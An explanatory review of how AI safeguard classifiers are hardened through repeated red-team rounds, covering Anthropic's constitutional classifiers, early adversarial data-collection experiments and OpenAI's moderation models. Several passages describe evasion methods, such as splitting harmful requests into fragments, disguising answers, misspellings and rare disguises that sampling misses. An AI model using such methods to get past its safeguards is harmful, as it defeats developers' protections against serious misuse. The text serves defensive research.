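# Retraining safeguard classifiers after repeated red-team rounds

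## What a safeguard classifier is and what happens in a round of hardening

A safeguard classifier (or guard model) is a model, separate from an AI system or attached to it, that decides whether to block a user's message or the system's answer. Developers add these classifiers to large language models, which power chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude, mainly to stop people from getting help with serious harm such as building chemical or biological weapons. OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic have each built several versions. People keep finding ways past the classifiers, so developers recruit testers to attack them, a practice called red-teaming. A red-team round is a period of attacks on a fixed version of a classifier. The developer then fixes the weaknesses the attacks revealed, and another round begins.

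### Around the model

A chatbot usually has some protection before anyone adds a classifier, because its developer has trained it to refuse harmful requests. Refusal training changes the model itself, so the same network that can produce dangerous chemistry instructions also has to determine whether to refuse. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to produce content that its safeguards are meant to block.

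A safeguard classifier does not change the model it guards. An input classifier scores the user's message, and if the score is too high, the user gets no answer. An output classifier scores the answer. Chatbots show their answers token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one) as they produce them, so an output classifier has to keep rescoring the unfinished text and cut it off if the score gets too high. It cannot take back what the user has already read. Two other common designs are the exchange classifier, which judges the answer together with the conversation that produced it, and the linear probe, which reads the guarded model's internal activations and takes very little compute.

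Because the classifier is separate from the model it guards, a developer can respond to a successful attack by retraining only the classifier. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that the team at Anthropic first fine-tuned the model itself on attacks that had worked. In these preliminary experiments, the training did not generalize reliably, for instance from ordinary text to code.

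The team also measured what each layer adds by replaying a sample of prompts from their red-teaming programme. A helpful-only model, trained without safety refusals, gave harmful answers to about 16% of them. Refusal training reduced that only to about 14%. Adding an input classifier brought it down to 2%, and adding an output classifier as well brought it down to 0.5%. The 16% is oddly low for a model with no safeguards, and the team thinks this is probably because attackers had reworded many questions until they no longer asked for quite the same thing. More importantly, the prototype that the red-teamers attacked refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which made it unusable in deployment.

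### Thresholds and rates

A classifier produces a score, and the system blocks an exchange when the score is above a threshold. Lowering the threshold makes the classifier flag more attacks and more harmless use. The true-positive rate is the share of attacks that the classifier flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless inputs or exchanges that it flags.

Developers commonly choose the false-positive rate they can live with and work back to the threshold. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, write this down exactly. Take a set *C* of harmless prompts, let *s(x)* be the classifier's score for prompt *x*, and let α be the false-positive budget. The threshold is then

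τ = Q₁₋α({*s(x)* : *x* in *C*}),

where Q₁₋α is the point below which a share 1 − α of the scores fall. With 1,000 harmless prompts and a budget of 1%, the threshold sits just under the ten highest scores.

The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that obtain content meeting a stated criterion for harm. It can be lower than the share that gets past the classifier, because the model may still refuse or give an answer too vague to be useful.

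A universal jailbreak, one prompting strategy that gets detailed answers to the vast majority of harmful questions in a domain, matters far more than other successful attacks. Sharma and colleagues concentrate on universal jailbreaks because they are worried about people without expertise. Such a person would need help at many steps and could not tell a wrong answer from a right one, and so gains little from an attack that works only occasionally.

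An adaptive attack is one designed against the particular defence being tested. The term predates chatbots. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) used it in advice to researchers defending machine-learning systems, mainly image classifiers, against deliberately misleading inputs.

### An invented example

Suppose a chatbot handles a million conversations a day, and 20 of them are attacks. For simplicity, assume every attack the classifier misses succeeds. The developer can run version 1 of its classifier at a threshold of 0.9 or 0.5. The developer has also trained version 2 and chosen a threshold that gives it the same false-positive rate as version 1 at 0.9.

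| Classifier | False-positive rate | Harmless conversations blocked per day | Attacks stopped | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1, threshold 0.9 | 0.1% | about 1,000 | 12 of 20 | 40% |
| Version 1, threshold 0.5 | 2% | about 20,000 | 18 of 20 | 10% |
| Version 2, retrained | 0.1% | about 1,000 | 16 of 20 | 20% |

Lowering version 1's threshold from 0.9 to 0.5 cuts the attack success rate from 40% to 10%, but the classifier itself has not improved. The change stops six more attacks and blocks 19,000 more harmless conversations, over 3,000 for each additional attack stopped. At 0.9, only 12 of roughly 1,012 blocks hit an attacker, and at 0.5 the proportion falls to 18 in about 20,000, or fewer than one in a thousand.

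Version 2 is the real improvement because it stops four more attacks than version 1 at the same false-positive rate. But a developer who published only attack success rates would rank it below version 1 with a lower threshold, and would rank a classifier that blocked every conversation first, at 0%. A fall in attack success is therefore weak evidence of improvement unless the false-positive rate has stayed the same.

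Carlini and colleagues suggest plotting the whole trade-off for any defence that rejects inputs. The usual tool is a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold. Researchers often summarise the curve by the area under it, but Tehabsim and colleagues warn against relying on that number. It averages over thresholds that no one would deploy, and a detector can have a large area and still miss most attacks of a particular kind at a false-positive rate of 1%. They recommend reporting how many attacks of each kind the detector catches at a fixed, low false-positive rate.

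### One round from start to finish

At the start of a round, the developer freezes one version of the system, including its thresholds, and keeps it unchanged while people attack it, so that the final tally applies to a single version.

The defender must then decide how much to tell the attackers. Carlini and colleagues hold that a defender should assume the attacker knows how the defence works, since designs do not stay secret. Anthropic accordingly described its system's architecture to its red-teamers. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) goes further and recommends giving the red team advantages, such as full knowledge of the safeguards or loosened thresholds, because a determined criminal might put in much more effort than a hired tester. It also recommends keeping the red team separate from the people who build the safeguards, because the builders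 would bring their own blind spots to the attack.

The developer next grades the answers the attacks produced, often with a rubric that counts how many items each answer contains from a list drawn from answers given by an unguarded model. Someone then has to work out why each successful attack worked, and the fault may not be in the classifier. During Anthropic's programme, the team traced one apparent universal jailbreak to a deployment bug that retraining would not have fixed. The system kept sending up to 128 tokens after the output classifier had flagged the answer.

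If the classifier is at fault, the developer can add the attacks, or variations on them, to its training data. If the classifier is trained from written rules, as Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are, the developer can rewrite the rules that define forbidden content. The developer can also change the architecture, meaning the inputs the classifiers receive and the way they are combined. Lowering the threshold is another option, which is quick but has the drawback shown in the table.

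The right fix depends on why the classifier failed. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a round at Anthropic where adding more training examples alone would probably not have been enough. The older system had one classifier for inputs and another that saw only outputs. Attackers got around it by scattering fragments of a harmful request across harmless material, or by having the model disguise its answer. Some of the disguised answers made no sense without the question, which the output classifier never saw. The team therefore replaced both classifiers with a single exchange classifier that reads the question and answer together.

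Any such change shifts the scores, so the threshold has to change too, because a 0.9 from the new version may not mean what it meant before. Cunningham and colleagues set both the old and the new system to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, which makes the two comparable. At that setting, red-teamers found serious breaks less than half as often per query in the new system as in the old, though the counts are small (13 in the old system and 2 in the new).

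Each classifier in a system has its own threshold. Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of thresholds for their input and output classifiers, discarded those that exceeded any of several false-positive limits, and kept the one that caught the most attacks. One limit allowed the false-positive rate on multi-turn WildChat conversations to rise by at most 0.5 percentage points.

A classifier's false-positive rate depends heavily on the harmless text used to measure it. Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds for a 5% false-positive rate on a curated set of instructions, then tested them on prompts from real users. One detector guarding a Llama 2 model flagged 23.6% of the harmless prompts in one real-user collection and 20% in another. If the invented chatbot's false-positive rate rose by the same factor as in the first collection, its 1,000 wrongly blocked conversations a day would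 become about 4,700.

The last step is the retest, which needs both old attacks and new attackers. It needs old attacks because a repair can reopen a hole. When Tehabsim and colleagues changed the example prompts that their detectors used for reference, coverage of one family of attacks sometimes improved while coverage of others got worse. But testing only on old attacks makes the defence look stronger than it is. Carlini and colleagues caution against testing only with attacks that were also used in training, since the defence may have overfitted, learning little beyond the peculiarities of those attacks. Cunningham and colleagues guarded against this in one of their tests by using about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers whose work had never been used in classifier training. That is a fairer test, but these attackers had not been trying to beat the new classifiers in particular, so a fresh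 round of live attacks is still needed.

### Passing every known attack

A classifier learns from a finite set of examples, but there is no practical limit to the ways a request can be phrased. The classifier will get some phrasings wrong, and ordinary testing may never find them. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion, where a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the failure. Attackers search for the failure deliberately rather than at random, and they can reuse it once they find it.

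This is why Carlini and colleagues call defending against non-adaptive attacks "necessary but not sufficient". A defender wants to show that no attack works, and a list of failed attacks can only be partial evidence for that.

A safeguard that blocks one kind of attack can miss another. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), one safeguard blocked all 100 prompts that carried a fixed suffix but none of 100 prompts in fluent language, at the same threshold. Not every safeguard is this uneven, as the paper's guard model blocked between 96% and 98% of each class. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) deals with a related problem, instructions that an attacker plants in material an AI agent will read. It reports success rates of up to 50% for adaptive attacks against defences that let few fixed attacks through.

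New prompts can lower a classifier's accuracy even when attackers haven't adapted them to it. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports that one guard model fell from 91% accuracy on public benchmark prompts to 34% on 145 newly written ones. Some of that drop may be because the new prompts were harder. Still, 34% is worse than guessing on a two-way decision, which suggests that the benchmark score was a poor guide to accuracy on unfamiliar prompts.

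### Why developers keep going

Repairing a classifier can be useful even if there is always another attack, because the attacks that still work can be worse for the attacker. Cunningham and colleagues, who write that no defence is perfectly robust, tried two attacks on Claude Opus 4 that combined scattered requests with disguised answers. They had the model answer graduate-level science questions under each attack, and its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and to 49% with the other. The gap between those two results suggests, however, that a cleverer attack could preserve more of the model's ability.

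*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) sets out how a hypothetical developer might argue that its safeguards keep risk low even if its classifiers can be broken. The argument requires that evasion take long enough for most would-be attackers to give up, and that the developer notice when evasion is getting easier and respond before the risk passes an agreed limit. The hypothetical developer uses both refusal training and classifiers, continues red-teaming after release, and adds newly discovered jailbreaks to the training data for both every 24 hours. Someone who needs weeks of help may then get only a few answers out of a jailbreak before it stops working. In *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, the UK AI Security Institute likewise asks developers to plan for regular reassessment, because safeguards that were good enough at launch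 may no longer be so as new jailbreaks appear.

The timing argument only covers harms that take time. Clymer and colleagues concede that if a few answers could do serious damage, the developer probably could not update its safeguards quickly enough, and they leave that case unresolved.

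## The first multi-round experiments, 2019 to 2022

Researchers were running red-team rounds on text classifiers before ChatGPT was released. In their method, which they called human-and-model-in-the-loop data collection, people write examples while a live model responds to each one, and the examples it gets wrong become training data for the next model. *Dynabench* (2021) describes a shared platform for this work, where each round starts from the best model so far. Three experiments used the method to harden classifiers that detect offensive messages, hate speech and descriptions of injury. The material was much milder than weapons advice and the classifiers were small, but the researchers published enough detail to show what retraining fixed and what drawbacks it had.

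### Offensive messages

In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) started with a classifier trained on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Crowdworkers tried to write messages that they considered offensive but the classifier labelled safe. They could earn up to five points, with two tries at each point. Once the team had 1,000 successful messages, it retrained the classifier and began the next round. From round 2 on, a message had to get past both the newest classifier and the original one. Fewer than 1% of messages got past the newest classifier but not the original, so this extra condition made little difference.

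For each retraining, the team combined the attacks from every round so far with the original Wikipedia comments and harmless small talk, using nine harmless messages per attack. The workers' average score fell from 4.56 points in round 1 to 2.56 in round 2 and 1.6 in round 3. The share of messages that got past the classifiers fell from 74.3% to 31.1% and then to 18.3%.

The team kept 100 attacks from each round for testing. It also trained a comparison classifier on 3,000 offensive messages that people wrote without trying to fool a classifier. The table shows the share of test attacks that each version caught.

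| Classifier | Round 1 attacks | Round 2 attacks | Round 3 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Retrained after round 1 | 70% | 0% | 22% |
| Retrained after round 2 | 81% | 57% | 0% |
| Retrained after round 3 | 86% | 59% | 50% |
| Comparison classifier | 58% | 20% | 8% |

The scores of zero result from the experiment's design, since a message counted as an attack only if it beat the classifiers in use at the time. Apart from those zeros, later versions did better on earlier attacks. The comparison classifier did badly on attacks from rounds 2 and 3, so training on more ordinary offensive messages could not replace training on attacks. *RvB* (2026) turns testing later versions on earlier attacks into a standard measure, "cross-round defense efficacy", to detect whether a guardrail has forgotten old attacks.

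After retraining, the final version still missed half of the round 3 test attacks, although its training data included other attacks from the same round. Of the 100 test attacks that got past the second retrained version, the first retrained version would have caught 22, which suggests that retraining had introduced some new weaknesses. The other 78 got past both versions.

The attacks became less obvious. About 18% of the offensive messages written with no classifier to beat contained profanity, compared with 2.6% of round 1 attacks and 1.2% of round 3 attacks. Attackers relied more on negation, figures of speech and insults that require some knowledge of the world to recognise.

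In a fourth round, the team had workers write replies within a conversation, but showed the classifier only the reply. The workers' average score rose to 2.89, because they could now write messages that were harmless on their own but hurtful as replies. By the paper's other measure, the setback was even larger, with 76.8% of messages getting through. The two figures are hard to reconcile, but both show that three rounds of hardening gave limited protection against an attack that the classifier lacked the information to detect. Dinan and colleagues found that giving their classifier the conversation, clearly separated from the reply, raised its F1 score on these attacks from 59.0 to 66.4. F1 runs up to 100 and penalises both missed attacks and false alarms. Anthropic's exchange classifier addressed a similar lack of context years later.

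On ordinary Wikipedia comments, the final version caught 86.1% of offensive comments, up from 81.5% for the original, but the share of its flags that were correct fell from 85.3% to 71.4%. These figures imply that it wrongly flagged about two and a half times as many harmless comments as the original. For the comparison classifier, the same calculation gives an increase of only about a quarter. The team had also readjusted the cut-off after each retraining to suit the attack data, so some of the fall in the workers' scores may have come from flagging more comments overall rather than from better distinguishing offensive comments from harmless ones.

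### Hate speech

Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from the Worst*, dealt with false alarms more directly. The team hired and trained 20 annotators to write both hateful text that the classifier might miss and harmless text that it might flag. The annotators produced about 10,000 entries in each of four rounds.

The annotators' instructions changed each round. In round 1 they came up with their own ideas, and in round 2 they worked from a list of 22 types of wording, nearly all chosen because earlier research suggested that classifiers would misclassify them. In round 3 they took inspiration from real hateful material online, and in round 4 each annotator also focused on hatred of one group. From round 2 on, half the entries were small edits to existing text that reversed its correct label. Annotators wrote these edits without seeing how the classifier responded.

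The first classifier's training set, drawn from 11 public collections, held 468,928 entries, so adding a few thousand new ones could easily have had little effect. The team therefore tried repeating each round's data different numbers of times and kept what worked best on development data, which was five copies for round 1, a hundred for round 2 and one for round 3. The number of copies made little difference, with performance typically varying by little more than 5% across the options. Keeping the old data mattered more. A classifier trained on round 1 alone scored 92.2 on that round's test set and 47.7 on round 3's, where the final cumulative classifier scored 75.9 (again F1, here averaged over hateful and harmless text).

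| Round | Error on all entries | Hateful entries passed | Harmless entries flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.7% | 49.2% | 64.6% |
| 2 | 34.3% | 29.7% | 38.9% |
| 3 | 27.8% | 35.1% | 20.5% |
| 4 | 27.7% | 31.7% | 23.7% |

The overall error rate roughly halved and then levelled off. The two right-hand columns show that annotators got hateful text past the classifier slightly more often in rounds 3 and 4 than in round 2, so all of the later improvement came from fewer false alarms. The classifier may still have been getting better at recognising hate, because the hateful entries had become harder. (The paper's prose swaps the figures for hateful and harmless entries. The figures here follow its table, which the number of entries in each class confirms.)

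The share of hateful entries expressing implicit or subtle abuse rose from 15% in round 2 to 29% in round 4. Across the rounds where annotators recorded the type of abuse, such entries fooled the classifier 46.4% of the time, compared with 18.2% for threats. Agreement between annotators, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (which equals 1 when everyone agrees), fell from 0.815 to 0.52 between the same two rounds. Some of the classifier's later "errors" were probably on entries that reasonable people would label differently.

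On the round 1 test set, which stayed fixed, the score rose from 44.8 for the first classifier to 90.2 after one retraining and 92.0 by the end. But the first retraining did not improve performance on later attacks. On round 3's test set, the retrained classifier scored 62.9, slightly below the 66.1 of the version it replaced.

HateCheck, a separate suite of 3,728 test cases, was the nearest thing to an outside check. Accuracy rose from 60% for the first classifier to 95% for the last, which performed similarly on hateful and harmless cases. The second classifier reached 91% on hateful cases but did worse than the first on harmless ones. Vidgen and colleagues warn that their round 2 list exploited weaknesses similar to those HateCheck tests, so the two were not fully independent. Because its cases are constructed, HateCheck also gives little indication of how often the classifier would flag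 everyday posts.

### Descriptions of injury

In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had the more ambitious goal of building a classifier that would almost never fail, even under attack. A language model continued short excerpts from stories, and the classifier had to reject any continuation in which someone got hurt. The team chose injury because non-experts can easily recognise it.

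The classifier faced a different kind of attack in each of three rounds. Contractors first wrote 1,492 examples by hand. GPT-3 then paraphrased them, and the team kept the paraphrases that still got past the classifier. In the third round, contractors used software that suggested wording changes. The team added each batch to the training data and removed an equal number of ordinary excerpts. Every version therefore trained on 166,210 examples, and any improvement came from the kind of data rather than the amount.

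With the software, attackers took an average of 13 minutes to find a failure in the original classifier and 26 minutes in the final one. Without it, the average rose from 20 minutes to 44, though the last figure is uncertain (95% confidence interval 31 to 67). Later versions also did better on attacks aimed at earlier ones. Attacks that beat the final version worked nearly as well on its predecessors, which suggests that its remaining weaknesses were mostly present in earlier versions.

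Stricter blocking can't explain the gain, because the false-positive rate on ordinary story excerpts was 25.5% for the original classifier and 24.5% for the final one. Rates that high would be intolerable in most chatbots, but here the language model could generate another continuation, and readers liked the filtered stories about as much as the unfiltered ones. The original and final classifiers each missed 2 of 2,447 injuries in ordinary excerpts, too few misses to show whether one was better at catching them.

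The 26-minute average also depends on who was attacking. The many contractors, who were looking for any failure, mostly found indirect or ambiguous injuries, especially against the later versions. A Redwood researcher using the same software took about an hour to get a character's unmistakable death past the classifier, which was the kind of failure that mattered most and one the contractors had not found.

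Ziegler reassessed the project four months later under his username, dmz (2022), in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project [Redwood Research]*. He wrote that the team had fallen well short of its goal and that its original announcement had been too positive. He suspected that much of the measured gain came from the classifier learning to spot signs of text produced with the attack software. That would make it safer against those attacks but not much better at recognising injuries.

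### Better classifiers or different attackers

If attackers succeed less often in round 3 than in round 1, the classifier may have improved, but the attackers may also have become bored or kept repeating tricks that no longer work. Redwood's contractors said that attacking without the software was significantly more frustrating, and frustrated people may not try as hard. Vidgen and colleagues, by contrast, thought their error rates understated the classifier's progress because the annotators were becoming more skilled.

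Repetition was a problem in both projects. Some of the hate-speech annotators reused one sentence pattern and changed only the group it named, until the team banned the practice. In round 2, the classifier scored well on test data from annotators who had also written its training data, but much worse on text from other annotators. From then on, the team took about half of each test set from new annotators. At Redwood, many contractors found a simple tactic and kept using it. The team updated the classifier only once while collecting attacks made with the software. dmz recommended collecting attacks in many small batches and retraining after each, so that a tactic would stop working before it filled the dataset.

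Redwood's timing test controlled for changes in the attackers better than a comparison between rounds can. Each day, the team randomly assigned each contractor one of the four classifiers without revealing which. Since the same people attacked old and new versions over the same two weeks, fatigue or growing skill should have affected all versions about equally.

*Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (Wallace, Williams and colleagues, 2021) used a different control. Over 20 rounds, crowdworkers wrote statements meant to fool a model that judged whether a statement followed from a passage. One group faced a model that the team retrained after every round, and another faced a model that never changed. Workers' success fell against the retrained model and stayed roughly constant against the fixed one. If declining effort had been the main cause of the fall, success should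 have fallen against both. This is good evidence that retraining can produce a real improvement, though the task did not involve blocking harmful text. The workers facing the retrained model also wrote more varied statements, so human attackers don't inevitably become repetitive.

Automated attackers may be especially prone to losing variety. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, found that attack models kept only 61% to 63% of their original variety after 12 rounds, while their success rate rose. *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) reports that attacks resembling earlier successes were more likely to succeed, even when the defender never changed. A developer who relies on such attackers could see a classifier improve steadily against an ever narrower set of attacks. Similar doubts apply to any comparison between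 rounds, including Anthropic's comparisons of versions of its constitutional classifiers.

Later results differ on how many rounds are worth running. Wallace and colleagues found that ordinary examples were the better training data for the first four rounds. By round 20, however, the model trained on attacks against the continually updated version made 26% fewer errors than one trained on ordinary examples. Experts had written the test set without trying to fool a model. The 2019 and 2020 experiments may therefore have stopped too early to show the full benefit. In *FORK* (2026), by contrast, an automated attacker and a guardrail took turns updating. Average attack success fell from 51.0% to 36.5% after the first guardrail update and to 32.7% after the second, but two more updates brought no further gain. Those figures come from the cases used in training, so they may overstate how well the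 guardrail works.

Even after 20 rounds, the model in Wallace and colleagues' experiment did only about as well on two established test sets built from other material as it had before the first round.

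## OpenAI's moderation models: active learning and red-team data

The experiments of 2019 to 2022 relied mostly on hired people to write new training examples. OpenAI could also learn from what its customers were sending to its models. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how the company used that traffic to train a classifier, and how it searched for faults that its test data had not exposed. OpenAI released the classifier in August 2022 as its moderation endpoint, a free service that scores a developer's text for several kinds of harmful content. At launch, OpenAI supported it only for traffic from its own models (*New and improved content moderation tooling*, 2022).

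### Written categories and checked labels

The team began with a written taxonomy of five categories: sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment. It divided some by severity. The most severe grade of hate, for example, covers threats and calls for violence against a group, and a lesser grade covers derogatory stereotypes. The taxonomy also lists text that annotators should not flag, such as a neutral mention of a group or a hateful remark quoted for comment. The classifier gives eight scores, one for each main category and three more for sexual content involving minors, threatening hate and graphic violence. No category covered instructions for committing a crime or making a weapon, so this first endpoint was not designed to stop that kind of help, which later safeguards mainly target.

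Vague instructions make annotators rely on their own judgment, which leads to inconsistent training labels. The team met regularly to review ambiguous cases and disagreements between the outside annotators and its own auditors, then rewrote the instructions with more examples.

Auditing the labels was difficult because harmful text is rare. In a random sample of traffic, 0.17% of texts were hateful, so an annotator who marked everything harmless would agree with the auditor on hate more than 99.8% of the time. For each category, the auditors therefore checked ten samples that annotators had labelled harmful, to find false alarms, and ten that the classifier rated more than 50% likely to be harmful, to find harmful texts that annotators had missed. The team then scored the annotators by F1, treating the auditors' labels as correct.

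Wrong labels still got through. To find them, the team periodically split the training data in half, trained a model on each half and had each model score the half it had not seen, since a model may memorise the wrong labels it trains on. The team flagged every example where the prediction disagreed with the label, then audited a random portion of them. If more than 30% of the audited examples had wrong labels, it sent the whole flagged set back for relabelling. This should work well for scattered mistakes, but it would probably miss a mistake that annotators made consistently, since both models would learn it.

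### Starting without examples

Threatening hate appeared in only 0.017% of sampled user prompts, and self-harm in 0.04%. The team found little public data for some categories, so it had GPT-3 write the first examples. The team's templates specified the subject and randomly varied details such as the narrator, the type of text and the standard of spelling. If a category still had too few examples after several rounds of collection, the team showed GPT-3 some real ones, had it write more and sent the results to annotators.

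The team also tried generating twice as many synthetic examples as it had labelled ones, taking each label from the prompt instead of from a person, but performance got worse. Markov and colleagues suspect that the noisy labels hurt the performance of a model that already had a large, carefully labelled dataset.

Public datasets had a different problem. They consist largely of short texts from places like Twitter and Wikipedia, whereas OpenAI's customers sent much longer texts, often with worked examples inside them. The team tried to bridge the gap with *domain adversarial training*, where "adversarial" refers to two parts of one network working against each other and has nothing to do with attackers. A component called the critic tries to give public and production texts different scores. The rest of the network learns to classify harm while making the two sources hard to tell apart:

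minimise { classification loss + λ × max | average critic score on public text − average critic score on production text | }

The maximum is over the critic's settings, and the team set λ to 0.01. The method needs no labels on the production text, so it was most useful at the start. The team measured results by AUPRC, the area under the curve of precision (the share of flags that are correct) against recall (the share of harmful texts the classifier catches). With public training data alone, the method raised AUPRC for self-harm on production text from 0.063 to 0.281. Once the training set included 60,000 labelled production samples, the method raised it only from 0.621 to 0.632, and AUPRC for hate fell slightly.

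### Choosing which traffic to label

Labelling random traffic wastes most of the annotators' time, since nearly all of it is harmless. In active learning, the current model helps choose which examples people label next. OpenAI's version drew a large random sample of production data, masked personal information and scored every text with the latest classifier. It then selected texts in three ways:

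- at random, so that part of the training data still resembled ordinary traffic;
- from texts scoring above a threshold in some category, which were likely to be harmful;
- from texts scoring closest to 0.5, where the classifier was least certain.

The team pooled the selections and reweighted them so that no single source dominated. Sampling weights were proportional to the square root of the number of samples sharing the same metadata, so a group 100 times as large as another got only ten times the weight. Annotators labelled the chosen texts, and the team trained a new classifier on the enlarged dataset and used it to score the next batch.

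To see how much the selection method mattered, the team ran the procedure twice, starting from the same 6,000 labelled public examples, once with active learning and once with random sampling. In each of three iterations, it trained a model, scored 500,000 production samples and added about 2,000 of them, with labels, to the training set. The table gives the share of selected samples that annotators placed in each category.

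| Category | Random sampling | Active learning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 1.49% | 25.53% | 17.1 |
| Hate | 0.17% | 3.09% | 18.2 |
| Violence | 0.48% | 9.92% | 20.7 |
| Harassment | 0.55% | 6.41% | 11.7 |
| Self-harm | 0.09% | 1.85% | 20.6 |
| Sexual, involving minors | 0.24% | 2.42% | 10.1 |
| Threatening hate | 0.03% | 0.67% | 22.3 |
| Graphic violence | 0.25% | 4.27% | 17.1 |

About 40% of the actively selected samples were harmful in some way, compared with 3.4% of the random ones. At the rates for threatening hate, the rarest category, 6,000 labels would yield about 40 examples with active learning and about two with random sampling.

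The resulting classifiers also improved more in every category, and Markov and colleagues report a gain of up to tenfold for rare ones. I am more confident in the direction of this difference than in its size.

The team tested on about 5,500 production samples. At the rate found by random sampling, that many would contain only one or two examples of threatening hate, so the result for that category is unreliable unless the team enriched the test set.

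### Faults that became training data

To find cases where the classifier gave the right answer for the wrong reason, the team deleted tokens from training examples one at a time until the score fell below 0.8, which left the few tokens the prediction depended on. This shortened the average example from 722.3 characters to 15.9. Using other companies' classifiers and keyword lists, the team estimated that about 97% of the remaining fragments were unsafe.

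That figure is less reassuring than it looks. A classifier that flagged every violent word, even in a news report or a warning, would also do well on this check, because the surviving fragment would still be a violent word.

The team reviewed the other 3% by hand. Full stops were raising some scores, and some fragments were nearly as long as the original text, suggesting that the classifier had memorised it. The classifier also handled typos and deliberate misspellings badly, and it tended to treat the phrase "all immigrants" on its own as hateful. It had learned this shortcut from 21 training examples containing the phrase, 17 of them hateful. All 21 came from HateCheck, the test suite that Vidgen and colleagues had used as an outside check on their own classifier.

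OpenAI staff also red-teamed each new version before release, looking for weaknesses that did not show up on the test data. They found that the "#" symbol raised hate scores, probably because many of the hateful training examples were short tweets. Words that can refer to race also raised the scores, so the classifier could mistake a complaint about black cats for racism.

To fix this second fault, the team wrote templates for insulting sentences and filled in the subject with either a demographic group, which made the sentence hateful, or an object such as a black blanket, which made it harmless. The classifier had to learn that neither the insult nor the group's name is enough to make a sentence hateful. Adding 69,000 of these examples raised AUPRC for hate from 0.417 to 0.551. For the "#" fault, the team changed the mix of text types in the training data.

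In the same comparison, AUPRC for graphic violence fell from 0.165 to 0.093 with the repair, though this may be noise because the figures average only three training runs. Some bias also remained. Markov and colleagues report that the word "gay" could still raise hate scores.

Most of these faults were false alarms. Misspelling is the fault an attacker could most obviously exploit. The team had only partly fixed the problems in that group when it published, and it left better data augmentation for later.

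### What traffic leaves out

Active learning of this kind is poor at finding successful attacks. An attack succeeds by getting a low score from the classifier, say 0.02. That score is below the selection threshold and too far from 0.5 to count as uncertain, so only random selection can pick up the attack.

Random selection is unlikely to find a rare disguise. If one message in 100,000 contains a disguise that works, a pool of 500,000 messages would hold about five. If 700 of the 2,000 texts labelled in each iteration are selected at random, the chance of labelling any of those five would be about 0.7% per iteration, and the team would need about 140 iterations, on average, to come across one. A red-teamer or an attacker looking for such a disguise might find it in an afternoon.

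For ordinary errors, production data is more useful. When the team added 60,000 labelled production samples to the public and template data, AUPRC rose from 0.551 to 0.843 for hate and from 0.086 to 0.621 for self-harm, much larger gains than the templates had produced. A few staff could not have anticipated the range of things customers write. But the team measured those gains on production traffic, where production data should help most, and published no equivalent test on attacks. The classifier might well have done worse on attacks, as did the comparison classifier of Dinan and colleagues, which had never trained on them.

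Red-team data also does not show how often phrases or behaviors occur in production. If nearly every training example with a certain phrase is an attack, the classifier may learn to flag the phrase itself, as it did with "all immigrants". Production samples that contain the phrase in harmless use can correct this.

Markov and colleagues expected repeated red-teaming to make the classifier more robust over time. They acknowledged that testing each version internally did not scale, and planned a pipeline like the one for traffic, with an interface inspired by Dynabench and Redwood's attack software. Their paper does not report the number of attacks or their success rate, and it does not compare resistance between successive versions.

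### The endpoint from 2022 to late 2026

The largest announced change came in September 2024, when OpenAI replaced its text-only model with one built on GPT-4o. *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) lists two new text categories, as well as support for images in six categories. The new text categories are "illicit", for advice on wrongdoing, and "illicit/violent", for wrongdoing that involves violence. They brought the endpoint closer to covering the dangerous instructions that the 2022 taxonomy left out, although OpenAI later built separate monitors for biology.

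The new model also improved on the original's weakness in languages other than English, which made up only about 5% of the original's training data. On OpenAI's internal test of 40 languages, the new model scored 42% better than its predecessor and improved in 98% of the languages. The largest gain was in Telugu, where its score was 6.4 times the original's.

OpenAI also calibrated the scores, so that roughly 80% of texts scoring 0.8 should violate the policy. It expected this to keep scores more consistent from one model to the next, so that developers would not have to reset their thresholds after every upgrade. OpenAI still warns in its moderation guide that policies based on scores may need recalibration. Calibration holds on average over the kind of text used to check it, so a low score on a deliberately disguised message does not reliably indicate that the message is unlikely to violate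 the policy.

In June 2026 OpenAI published more detail about the same model in *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers*. The document describes a training loop much like the 2022 one, combining de-identified real data, active learning, expert annotation and targeted synthetic examples. It also gives AUPRC by category, which allows a rough comparison with the original paper.

| Category | 2022 model | 2024 model |
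|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 0.970 | 0.950 |
| Hate | 0.797 | 0.790 |
| Violence | 0.737 | 0.875 |
| Harassment | 0.619 | 0.832 |
| Self-harm | 0.807 | 0.841 |
| Sexual, involving minors | 0.764 | 0.872 |
| Threatening hate | 0.727 | 0.711 |
| Graphic violence | 0.606 | 0.822 |

Five categories improved and three declined slightly. Both documents cite the same public dataset, but the 2026 figures include categories that did not exist in 2022, so OpenAI must have changed at least some of the labels or samples. AUPRC also depends on how common harmful text is in the test set. The large gains in harassment and graphic violence are probably real, but the small declines may not reflect worse performance.

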